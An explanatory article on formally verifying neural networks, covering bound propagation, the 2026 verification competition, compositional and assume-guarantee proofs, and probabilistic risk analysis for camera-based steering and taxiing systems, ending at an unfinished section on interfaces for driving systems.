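Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, a range that a network's output cannot leave for a given set of inputs. The neurons in these networks often apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two such neurons:

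*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2*x*), for *x* between 0 and 1

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, 2*x* − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output does too. Adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on *y*, which is too high to prove the limit.

The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. Simple ranges lose this information, but splitting the input at *x* = 0.5 recovers it:

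| Range of *x* | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Both halves stay below 1.5, and together they cover every input, so the limit is now proved. This technique is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and continues until it has settled every piece. The computed range can be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the network breaks the limit.

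A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (*z* + 1)/2 never lies below ReLU(*z*). Substituting 2*x* − 1 and 1 − 2*x* for *z* shows that the first neuron's output is at most *x* and the second's is at most 1 − *x*. Their sum is therefore at most *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1. These bounds still contain *x*, so they reflect that one neuron's output falls as the other's rises. CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines in this way.

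### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the landmark early method, in 2017. It treats verification as a logic problem. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations. The verifier checks whether any combination of states allows a counterexample. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though a good solver can rule out most of them in large groups.

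Katz's team applied Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes only five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each of these problems.

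Much of the progress since 2017 has come from the CROWN family of methods. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds, and β-CROWN includes the on-or-off choices from branch and bound in the calculation. Later versions rule out more combinations or handle functions other than ReLU. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) describes an addition that reduced the number of sub-problems by 96% in some cases.

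The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. It solved 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool without branch and bound solved 1,551, so nearly half of the problems were fairly easy.

The networks varied greatly in size:

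| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, so most of the network's 138 million parameters matter little to the proof. The ViT networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and their designers made them unusually small so that verifiers could handle them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

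Training a network to be easy to verify can also make it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition classified only 57% of unaltered test images correctly. For 35% of the test images, a verifier proved that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range would not alter a correct answer.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer reported a last-minute bug in its handling of counterexamples. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers work with limited precision. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, which would matter more for a safety argument than faster verification.

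### Does verification have to take exponential time?

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

One such problem, 3-SAT, shows why. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test this clause:

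ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

The output is 1 if the clause fails, which happens only when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true. Otherwise it is 0. A network with one such neuron for each clause can add up the outputs, and the sum is 0 only if every clause holds. A few extra neurons reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The competition includes 100 networks based on this idea, partly because their designer knows the right answers and can use them to catch faulty verifiers.

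NP-completeness doesn't prove that verification takes exponential time. If P equals NP, every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, and whether P equals NP is still an open question, as Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

For a stronger conclusion, researchers could rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with *n* variables. The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slower than *n*, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both companies also produced versions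 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

This hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that network verification must take exponential time. Verification may still be hard, and it may not have an algorithm as fast as the new one for 3-SAT, because translating a network into a logical formula may require many more variables than the network has neurons.

The discovery also makes no difference to today's tools. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such algorithms will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the practical method that NeuralSAT builds on.

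### Contracts between layers

Verification tools often run out of memory before they run out of time. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) tested NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN on increasingly deep image classifiers. Both tools ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card when the networks had more than nine blocks of layers.

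The team's solution, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive pieces and verifies them separately. As with the contracts in the braking car, it proves that the numbers each piece passes on stay within certain ranges, and it assumes those ranges when verifying the next piece.

The difficulty is choosing the ranges. If they are too narrow, the first piece won't stay within them, and if they are too wide, the second piece can't guarantee the final result. In the team's example, a small network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that its first output is always larger than its second. CoVeNN cuts the network at a layer with two neurons and tries several ranges for them:

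| Step | First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute a rough bound | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | True, but too wide for the second piece |
| Sample some outputs | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | Too narrow, as some outputs fall outside |
| Try ranges in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | The verifier cannot prove them |
| Widen them as far as the verifier requires | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Both pieces pass |

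On 140 problems from seven networks, NeuralSAT alone solved 14, but CoVeNN solved 95 when it used NeuralSAT for the pieces. With α,β-CROWN, the total rose from 11 to 59. CoVeNN with NeuralSAT solved only 45 when it stopped after the rough bounds in the first row of the table. The deepest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN cut it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while neither verifier could prove any on its own.

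No tool solved the remaining 42 problems. All 140 problems concerned robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should have little or no effect on the output. The largest network had only 706,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

CoVeNN restores one part of layered verification, because results about the pieces combine into a result about the whole. But the pieces aren't units in the usual sense. Nobody can say what "the second neuron stays between −7 and 7" means for a car, and CoVeNN can only look for useful ranges once someone has supplied a requirement for the complete network. Retraining the whole network may change all the ranges. If developers freeze the first piece and retrain only the second, though, the first guarantee remains valid, as it would for an unchanged supplier part.

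Language models are further from this kind of proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is mainly about proofs about a network's internal mechanisms, but it also computed output bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds confirmed the next word for 40% of samples, and only for very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. They were not strict proofs, because the calculation could underestimate the possible change. To compensate, the researchers doubled a safety margin until the errors in their tests disappeared.

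### Proofs about steering

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end driving. They trained four networks in the CARLA simulator to steer a car from camera images at a constant 20 mph. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions, and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

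The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The team kept them small enough to verify by training each one to copy a larger network of the type NVIDIA had used.

To describe bad weather mathematically, the team captured two images from each position on the road, one clear and one degraded, and blended them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* · (*x*(degraded) − *x*(clear)), for *s* between 0 and 1

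At *s* = 0 the image is clear, at *s* = 1 it has the full effect of fog, night or low sun, and at *s* = 0.5 each pixel is halfway between the two. The verifier therefore handles one unknown number for each position instead of thousands of pixels. The team divided the range of *s* into 16 parts and bounded the steering in each.

The next step was to work out how much steering error the car could tolerate. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164)/2, or 0.668 m, on each side. At speed *v*, a constant steering error δ moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by about

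*v*² · *T*² · δ / (2*L*)

after *T* seconds. With *v* = 8.94 m/s, *L* = 3.005 m and *T* = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84° uses up the 0.668 m. The networks expressed steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the tolerance was 0.84/70, or 0.0120.

For every position, the verifier calculated how far bad conditions could move the steering away from the same network's output on the clear image. The team averaged these changes over the lap and compared the result with the tolerance. It also drove three laps in each condition:

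| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained (5,152 neurons) | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained (15,456) | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear-trained (50,944) | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained (101,888) | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

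The bounds agreed with the driving in 10 of 12 cases, and no car driven by a network with a proof left its lane. That count excludes the team's four cases in clear conditions, where the change is zero by definition. The six agreements on the highway are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team chose *T* = 1.85 s by observing how much steering error made cars leave the lane on that road. It used the same value on the arterial, where four of six cases agreed.

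The two disagreements arose because the proof allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every position, while a real lap used one strength throughout. The verifier found combinations of strengths that pushed the average steering change to about 1.2 times the tolerance, but the change stayed within the tolerance when the strength was constant. Driving every combination of ten strengths at the arterial's 133 positions would take 10¹³³ laps, whereas the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics card.

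The study's most striking claim is that the proofs found failures between the tested conditions. For the clear-trained network on the arterial, the largest average steering change came at an intermediate strength:

| Condition | Change at full strength | Largest change at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 of the tolerance | 1.01, at *s* = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 of the tolerance | 1.87, at *s* = 0.60 |

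This network would have passed a check of only the full-strength images in both conditions. The car left its lane on every lap, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. But they drove those laps at full strength, where the average change was within the tolerance. The laps therefore show that a serious failure can occur even when the average change is small. The failures predicted at *s* = 0.41 and *s* = 0.60 remain untested, and the team plans to drive laps under those conditions in future work.

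Averaging over the whole lap may be the reason. Suppose the steering error is five times the tolerance at ten consecutive positions and zero at the other 123. The average error is then 0.38 times the tolerance, although the car would have left its lane long before the tenth position. Errors to the left in one bend can also cancel errors to the right in another. The team had tried using the single worst image, but that test rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving might be a better compromise.

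A proof in this study therefore covers average steering and doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. For example, the mixed-trained network had a proof for the arterial in low sun, yet at its worst the car used the full 0.668 m of space. The calculation also compares the network's steering with its own steering in clear conditions, so it would miss a mistake the network makes in all weather.

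The blends only approximate real weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and moderately thick fog doesn't look like an even mixture of a clear image and a very foggy one. A blend of day and night resembles a double exposure. The team had also tried a physical model of fog whose images looked fairly similar to CARLA's, but the network reacted much more strongly to them than to the simulator's own fog. Rain didn't fit the method at all, because CARLA draws it differently each time.

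### Scale or specification?

Scale is a serious limit. Driving systems with billions of parameters are far larger than the networks in these studies, and keeping a network small can limit how well it drives. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-condition networks in two sizes for the arterial, and none passed a stricter driving test.

Even with a verifier that could settle any question about any network within a second, the developers of an end-to-end braking system could not formally specify what they want to prove, which is that the car brakes whenever there is an obstacle in its lane within 35 m. The output is easy to specify, because the network has to command braking. But the input set would have to contain every image that shows such an obstacle, and nobody can write that set down, for the same reason that nobody can fully define a pedestrian.

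Verifiers usually work with small changes to recorded images instead. A network that never brakes would pass, just as it would pass metamorphic tests. Larger changes don't solve the problem either. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set wide enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also contains images no camera could produce. A network might fail on those without being dangerous.

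A more promising approach is to generate the images from physical quantities. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, two numbers describe an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two more vary the appearance of the scene. A learned generator turns all four into an image, which the controller uses to steer. Engineers can then write requirements in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover puddles if the generator never draws them. A richer generator would make the specification more realistic but also enlarge the network that the verifier has to handle, which would worsen the problem of scale.

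Specification is still a harder limit than scale for a model that works from camera images. Faster hardware, tighter bounds and methods such as CoVeNN help with scale, but they can't supply a missing description of the inputs. In the steering study, the calculation took minutes, and a more elaborate version of CROWN improved the bounds very little. The main weaknesses came from two human choices, the blended images and the averaging.

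ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are five physical quantities. A small learned network that replaced only the decision software in the braking car would avoid it too, because its inputs would be distance and speed. Engineers could require the network to brake at every distance up to 35 m when the speed is 20 m/s, and current verifiers could probably prove that it does, or find a counterexample, in seconds. An end-to-end model has no interface that carries the distance, so engineers would have to express the same requirement in pixels.

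## Can a system be proved safe around a learned component?

Engineers can't specify every image that shows an obstacle, so they can try leaving the camera-based network out of the proof. They prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the network's outputs meet some condition, and separately check whether the outputs meet it. Most work on this idea concerns systems in which a learned network estimates where the vehicle is and a programmed controller decides what to do.

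### The assume-guarantee rule

The contracts of the braking car were an informal version of assume-guarantee reasoning. The formal version uses statements of the form ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that any system containing the component M has the property P if it satisfies the assumption A. The simplest rule combines two such statements:

If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The symbol ∥ means that the two components run together, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. In words, if M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then the two together ensure P.

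In the braking car, M₁ could be the decision software and the brakes, and M₂ the camera and the detector. A is the condition that the detector reports every obstacle by the time it is 35 m away, and P is the requirement that the car stops in time. Each part needs its own proof, but nobody has to analyse the whole car at once.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. For M₁, engineers prove that the car stops within three seconds of receiving the label "red". For M₂, they must show that the network labels images of red lights "red".

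The 2018 proposal for M₂ was to group training examples that are close together and share a correct answer, then use a verifier to prove that the network gives this answer everywhere in the region around each group. The team had done this for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks with five numerical inputs. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers, it verified 177 regions. The network could not give any wrong advice in 125 of them, and could not give one particular kind of wrong advice in the other 52.

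For a camera, though, such regions contain only images similar to known ones, so the second half of the rule remains unproved.

### Working out what the network must do

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead analysed the system without its network and calculated what any network would have to do to keep the system safe.

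One example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading from a camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction.

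The method has four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's position and heading into a few zones, and describe the controller and the aircraft's motion as moves between them.
2. Check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. (It was.)
3. Allow the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, find every sequence of events that ends in a violation, and trace each one back to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
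4. Forbid those estimates and allow everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the system safe.

In the coarsest version, with three zones for position and three for heading, suppose the aircraft is right of the centre and pointing right. Only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway, so the network's estimate has to be one that makes the controller turn left:

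| Network's estimate | Controller's command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right of centre, pointing right (correct) | Turn left | Safe |
| Right of centre, pointing straight | Turn left | Safe |
| At the centre, pointing right | Turn left | Safe |
| At the centre, pointing straight | Go straight | Leaves the taxiway |
| Right of centre, pointing left | Go straight | Leaves the taxiway |

The requirement forbids only errors that matter to the whole system, so the network may still make certain mistakes in this situation. This makes the requirement more useful than a demand for perfect accuracy. It also differs from weighting a detector's mistakes by their effect on a plan, because the limit on errors follows from a proof.

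Error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues published for TaxiNet show how much difference this makes. In this situation, the network estimates the position correctly 60.2% of the time and the heading 51.6% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, as the team's model assumes for simplicity, both estimates are right only 31% of the time, but the combined estimate is acceptable 74% of the time. An unacceptable estimate 26% of the time would still be far too dangerous for a real aircraft.

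With three position zones, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, but the assumption about the sequence of estimates had only 7. With 101 zones, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The calculation never uses the network, so the number of weights in the network has no effect on it.

That is also the method's main limitation. It proves the first half of the assume-guarantee rule but not the second. The team considers a formal proof of the second half infeasible because it would require a precise model of the network, the camera, and all possible lighting and weather. Developers can instead use the assumption to test or train the network, or check the estimates while the aircraft is moving.

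Related work on perception contracts has the same gap. A perception contract limits how far a network's estimates may be from the truth, and researchers have used such limits to prove that a car stays in its lane. But according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers check whether the real network respects the limits only by comparing its inputs and outputs on collected data.

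### Replacing the network with its error rates

An assumption is also of little help if the network sometimes breaks it, as TaxiNet does. In that case engineers need to know how likely an accident is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its estimates for each true heading:

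| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft was pointing straight, for example, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%.

These rates turn the whole system into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

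P(*s*, *s*′) = Σ α(*s*, *y*), summed over every estimate *y* that leads to *s*′

Here α(*s*, *y*) is the share of images from state *s* for which the network gives the estimate *y*. Each estimate makes the controller issue a particular command, which moves the aircraft to a particular next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of ever reaching an error state, such as leaving the taxiway.

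The table's size depends on the number of possible estimates, so the method works equally well for a network with billions of weights. Calculating the risk over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

### Adding up scenarios

A single table of error rates can hide large differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TaxiNet network estimated an aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network estimated that the aircraft was pointing left more often (621 images) than straight (499).

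The team therefore made a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is a fixed number of steps in one condition, and a pair (A, b) summarises it. For each safe starting state, b gives the probability of an error during the scenario, and A gives the probability of ending in each safe state. (This A is a table of numbers, not an assumption.) The summary of two scenarios in a row is

(A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) = (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

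Suppose there is only one safe state. A bright stretch has an error probability of 0.01, so its summary is (0.99, 0.01), and a dark stretch with an error probability of 0.2 has the summary (0.8, 0.2). The probability of an error in a bright stretch followed by a dark one is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

The aircraft either fails in the bright stretch, or survives it and fails in the dark one.

With one safe state, the order of the stretches makes no difference. The TaxiNet model has 15 safe states, five positions with three headings each, and there the order does matter. Watson and colleagues calculated the worst-case error probability for two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting in the position given at the top of each column:

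| Lighting | On the line, pointing straight | Within 4.8 m of the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

Starting in the dark is worse than ending in the dark, probably because the aircraft can use a bright stretch to correct a poor starting position. If engineers don't separate the conditions, as in the last row, a single table gives a risk of 30.7% from a good start. That is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark.

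The second case study was a simulated model racing car that uses laser distance measurements. The scenarios were left turns, right turns and straight sections, and the car had at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle and facing forward:

| Track | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Four straight sections | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
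| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

The last two tracks are the same until the final turn, and the first three sections can cause failures in at most 6.0% of runs. The final left turn must therefore fail in at least 48% of the runs that reach it, even though four left turns in a row fail only 33.8% of the time from a good start. Presumably the earlier sections leave the car in a bad position for turning left. Recording only the failure rate of each kind of turn would miss this, but A also records where the car ends up.

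Engineers often don't know in advance which conditions a vehicle will meet. Suppose they find a condition on the starting position that holds again after every scenario the vehicle survives, and that limits the error probability of each scenario to ε. After *k* scenarios in any order, the total error probability is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in bright light, one such condition allows ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% after 10 stretches and 63% after 100. If the lighting can change, the team found a limit of 30.6% for each stretch, which gives 84% after five. For the racing car, ε was 0 on straight sections, 0.13 with right turns added and 0.74 with left turns as well. These limits are mathematically correct but mostly too high to be useful in practice. Watson and colleagues also advise readers not to take the probabilities too literally, since they come from highly simplified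 models of the two systems.

The method saves a lot of work. Calculating the summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and about 6 minutes for the racing car. Combining them to produce all the results in the two tables took less than 0.2 seconds. After collecting data for three kinds of track section, engineers can analyse any track made from those sections.

### When are the error rates reliable?

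Watson and colleagues assume that a network's error rates depend only on the condition and the zone the vehicle is in. But the zone around the taxiway's centre line is 3.2 m wide, and the network may perform differently at the edge of the zone than in the middle.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied this problem with an automatic braking system much like the braking car. In one experiment, a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away, and the probability of detecting the obstacle at distance *x* is

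1 / (1 + e^(0.1 · (*x* − 35)))

The probability is 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. Engineers who treat 30 to 40 m as one zone measure about 50%, which is too optimistic at 40 m, and errors like this can make an unsafe system look safe.

To solve this, the team used a range of probabilities for each zone. They calculated a range that allows for the limited number of images, then widened it by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes within the zone. The resulting range for the car's safety contained the true value for every zone width tested. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow zones. But narrow zones contain fewer images, which makes the first part of the range wider, so better precision requires more data. The proof also assumes that the estimated change within each zone is large enough, which the team largely confirmed in its experiments but can't guarantee elsewhere.

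Rare errors are another weakness. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the Markov chain. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The TaxiNet team tried calculating ranges instead of single values, but the program could not handle more than four steps within two hours, and it left out errors that never occurred in the data.

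The Markov chain also treats errors in successive images as independent. If they share a cause, such as long shadows on the taxiway, one wrong estimate is usually followed by another, and the real risk can be far higher than the calculated one. Measuring the error rates more accurately would not correct this.

Finally, the images have to be representative of the place where the system will work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fundamental gap between verifying a system under assumptions and knowing that those assumptions hold in use. Its method measures a range for each error rate in one environment and proves a limit on the risk for all rates within those ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely the error rates there are to fall within the same ranges. The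 result combines this likelihood with the risk limit, for example as 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time.

This is an honest way to state a guarantee, but the confidence depends on how the team combines the results for different states. The formal guarantee combines them in the most cautious way. In practice, the team prefers the median, because states with few images give unreliably low values. However, the median could stay high even if the network had become much worse in a third of the states. The approach also requires a known controller and a known model of the vehicle's motion.

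### Would this work for a monolithic model?

A monolithic model has no estimates to measure, but the calculation doesn't strictly need them. For each state of the vehicle, engineers could collect images and count how often the model outputs each command. If π(*s*, *u*) is the share of images from state *s* that lead to the command *u*, the Markov chain becomes

P(*s*, *s*′) = Σ π(*s*, *u*), summed over every command *u* that leads to *s*′

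This seems feasible for a car that steers along an empty road. Engineers would divide the car's position, heading and steering angle into zones and record the true position with each image. They could also derive requirements for the commands. In the taxiway example, the aircraft's motion alone implies that any model must turn left when the aircraft is right of the centre and pointing right.

The method can still be used without an interface, but its results are harder to reuse. If engineers change only the controller in the Boeing system, they can keep TaxiNet's error rates and repeat the calculation in seconds. Retraining a monolithic model to steer differently requires them to measure all its commands again.

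Memory is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. A model with memory may slow down if it saw her, but may not if it arrived too late. The car, the van and the pedestrian are in the same positions in both cases, but the commands differ, so one probability per state is not enough. Engineers could make the model's memory part of the state, but a learned memory may consist of hundreds of numbers with no clear meaning. Modular systems can have memory too, and Cleaveland's method also requires a controller without memory. But if a modular system's memory is a list of objects and their positions, engineers can describe it much more compactly.

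The number of states also grows quickly as road users are added. Suppose the car has 15 possible states, as in the TaxiNet model, and each other road user has 100 combinations of position and speed. With three other road users there are 15 × 100³, or 15 million, states. Collecting 100 images of each state would take 1.5 billion images, all labelled with the true state. If the system had a separate detector, engineers could measure its errors for one road user at a time, which might need only a few thousand combinations of distance, direction and type. This shortcut works only if one road user doesn't affect the detection of another, so it fails when a lorry hides a cyclist. A monolithic model doesn't allow even an approximate version of the shortcut, because its command depends on the whole scene.

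*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes mathematically how the image changes as the vehicle moves, with no need for counting. This bounds all the images that a range of positions can produce, and a verifier can use the bounds to work out where the vehicle might go. The method applies to networks that turn images directly into commands, but the paper demonstrates it on standard control problems, which are much simpler than driving on a street. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with cameras, still describes policies that learn from rewards or human examples as difficult to certify.

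None of these methods covers unlisted states. If the listed states include only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, they leave out a mattress on the motorway. Images with a mattress may be missing from the data, or engineers may have labelled them as an empty road, in which case the calculation counts driving straight on as safe. A modular car has the same problem if its detector recognises only listed types of object. More images of the listed states would make the calculated risk more precise, but that figure would still exclude the risk of hitting the mattress.

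## Can the layers be kept while their contents are learned?

The proofs about the taxiing aircraft worked because its controller received only two estimates from the network, position and heading. Some makers of driving systems want a similar arrangement on public roads, which they call a compound AI system, where people design an architecture that combines learned and programmed components. Others train a single network from sensors to controls, and one of their main objections to compound systems is the narrow interface.

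### What should the planner receive?

Mobileye divides driving at what it calls the sensing state, a description of the road users, lanes, drivable paths and obstacles around the car. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, defend this division with the bias-variance trade-off from statistics:

total error = approximation error + generalisation error

Approximation error, or bias, arises when a system cannot represent everything that matters. Generalisation error, or variance, arises when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Suppose the sensing state leaves out shop signs and where a pedestrian is looking. The planner can't use the pedestrian's gaze, which adds bias, but it also can't learn a false link between a shop sign and braking, which reduces variance.

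Developers of end-to-end systems reduce variance mainly with more data, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that this is enough. They imagine a million cars that each drive an hour a day and fail critically once in 10⁶ hours, so the fleet has one failure a day. The failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To reach one failure in 10⁷ hours, the developer has to fix 900 of these situations, which they estimate would take around three years.

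That is too optimistic, because every fix makes the next failure rarer. With *k* situations left, the fleet waits 1,000/*k* days on average for the next one. These waits, from *k* = 1,000 down to 101, add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years. However, a compound system with the same 1,000 weaknesses would take just as long to fix.

Their point about programming errors is stronger. End-to-end developers still write code by hand, but much of it selects and labels training data. Tesla, for instance, had to filter out examples of drivers rolling through stop signs. A bug in this code may be harder to find than one in the car's software, for which testing methods already exist.

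Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that the company develops independently, with programmed safety rules and several kinds of sensor. The post also promotes Mobileye's chips and driving products.

General Motors uses the same term for a looser design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes encoders that turn sensor data into embeddings, lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A decoder converts these into a readable map and the tracks of other road users. The planner receives both the readable outputs and the embeddings. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, expects this to make component tests possible and failures easier to trace, but gives no measurements. GM wants to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system, so it would benefit greatly from a reusable safety argument.

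In its account of ten lessons from driverless driving, Waymo calls the industry's early collections of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, but it also rejects putting everything into one black box. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's compromise, in which components exchange embeddings and engineers train them together, so training can use an error in the final path to adjust the parts that process the sensor data. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo uses in simulation, in training and in a separate check of each planned path.

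Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. The interview contains no figures to support this. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

### The case against hand-designed interfaces

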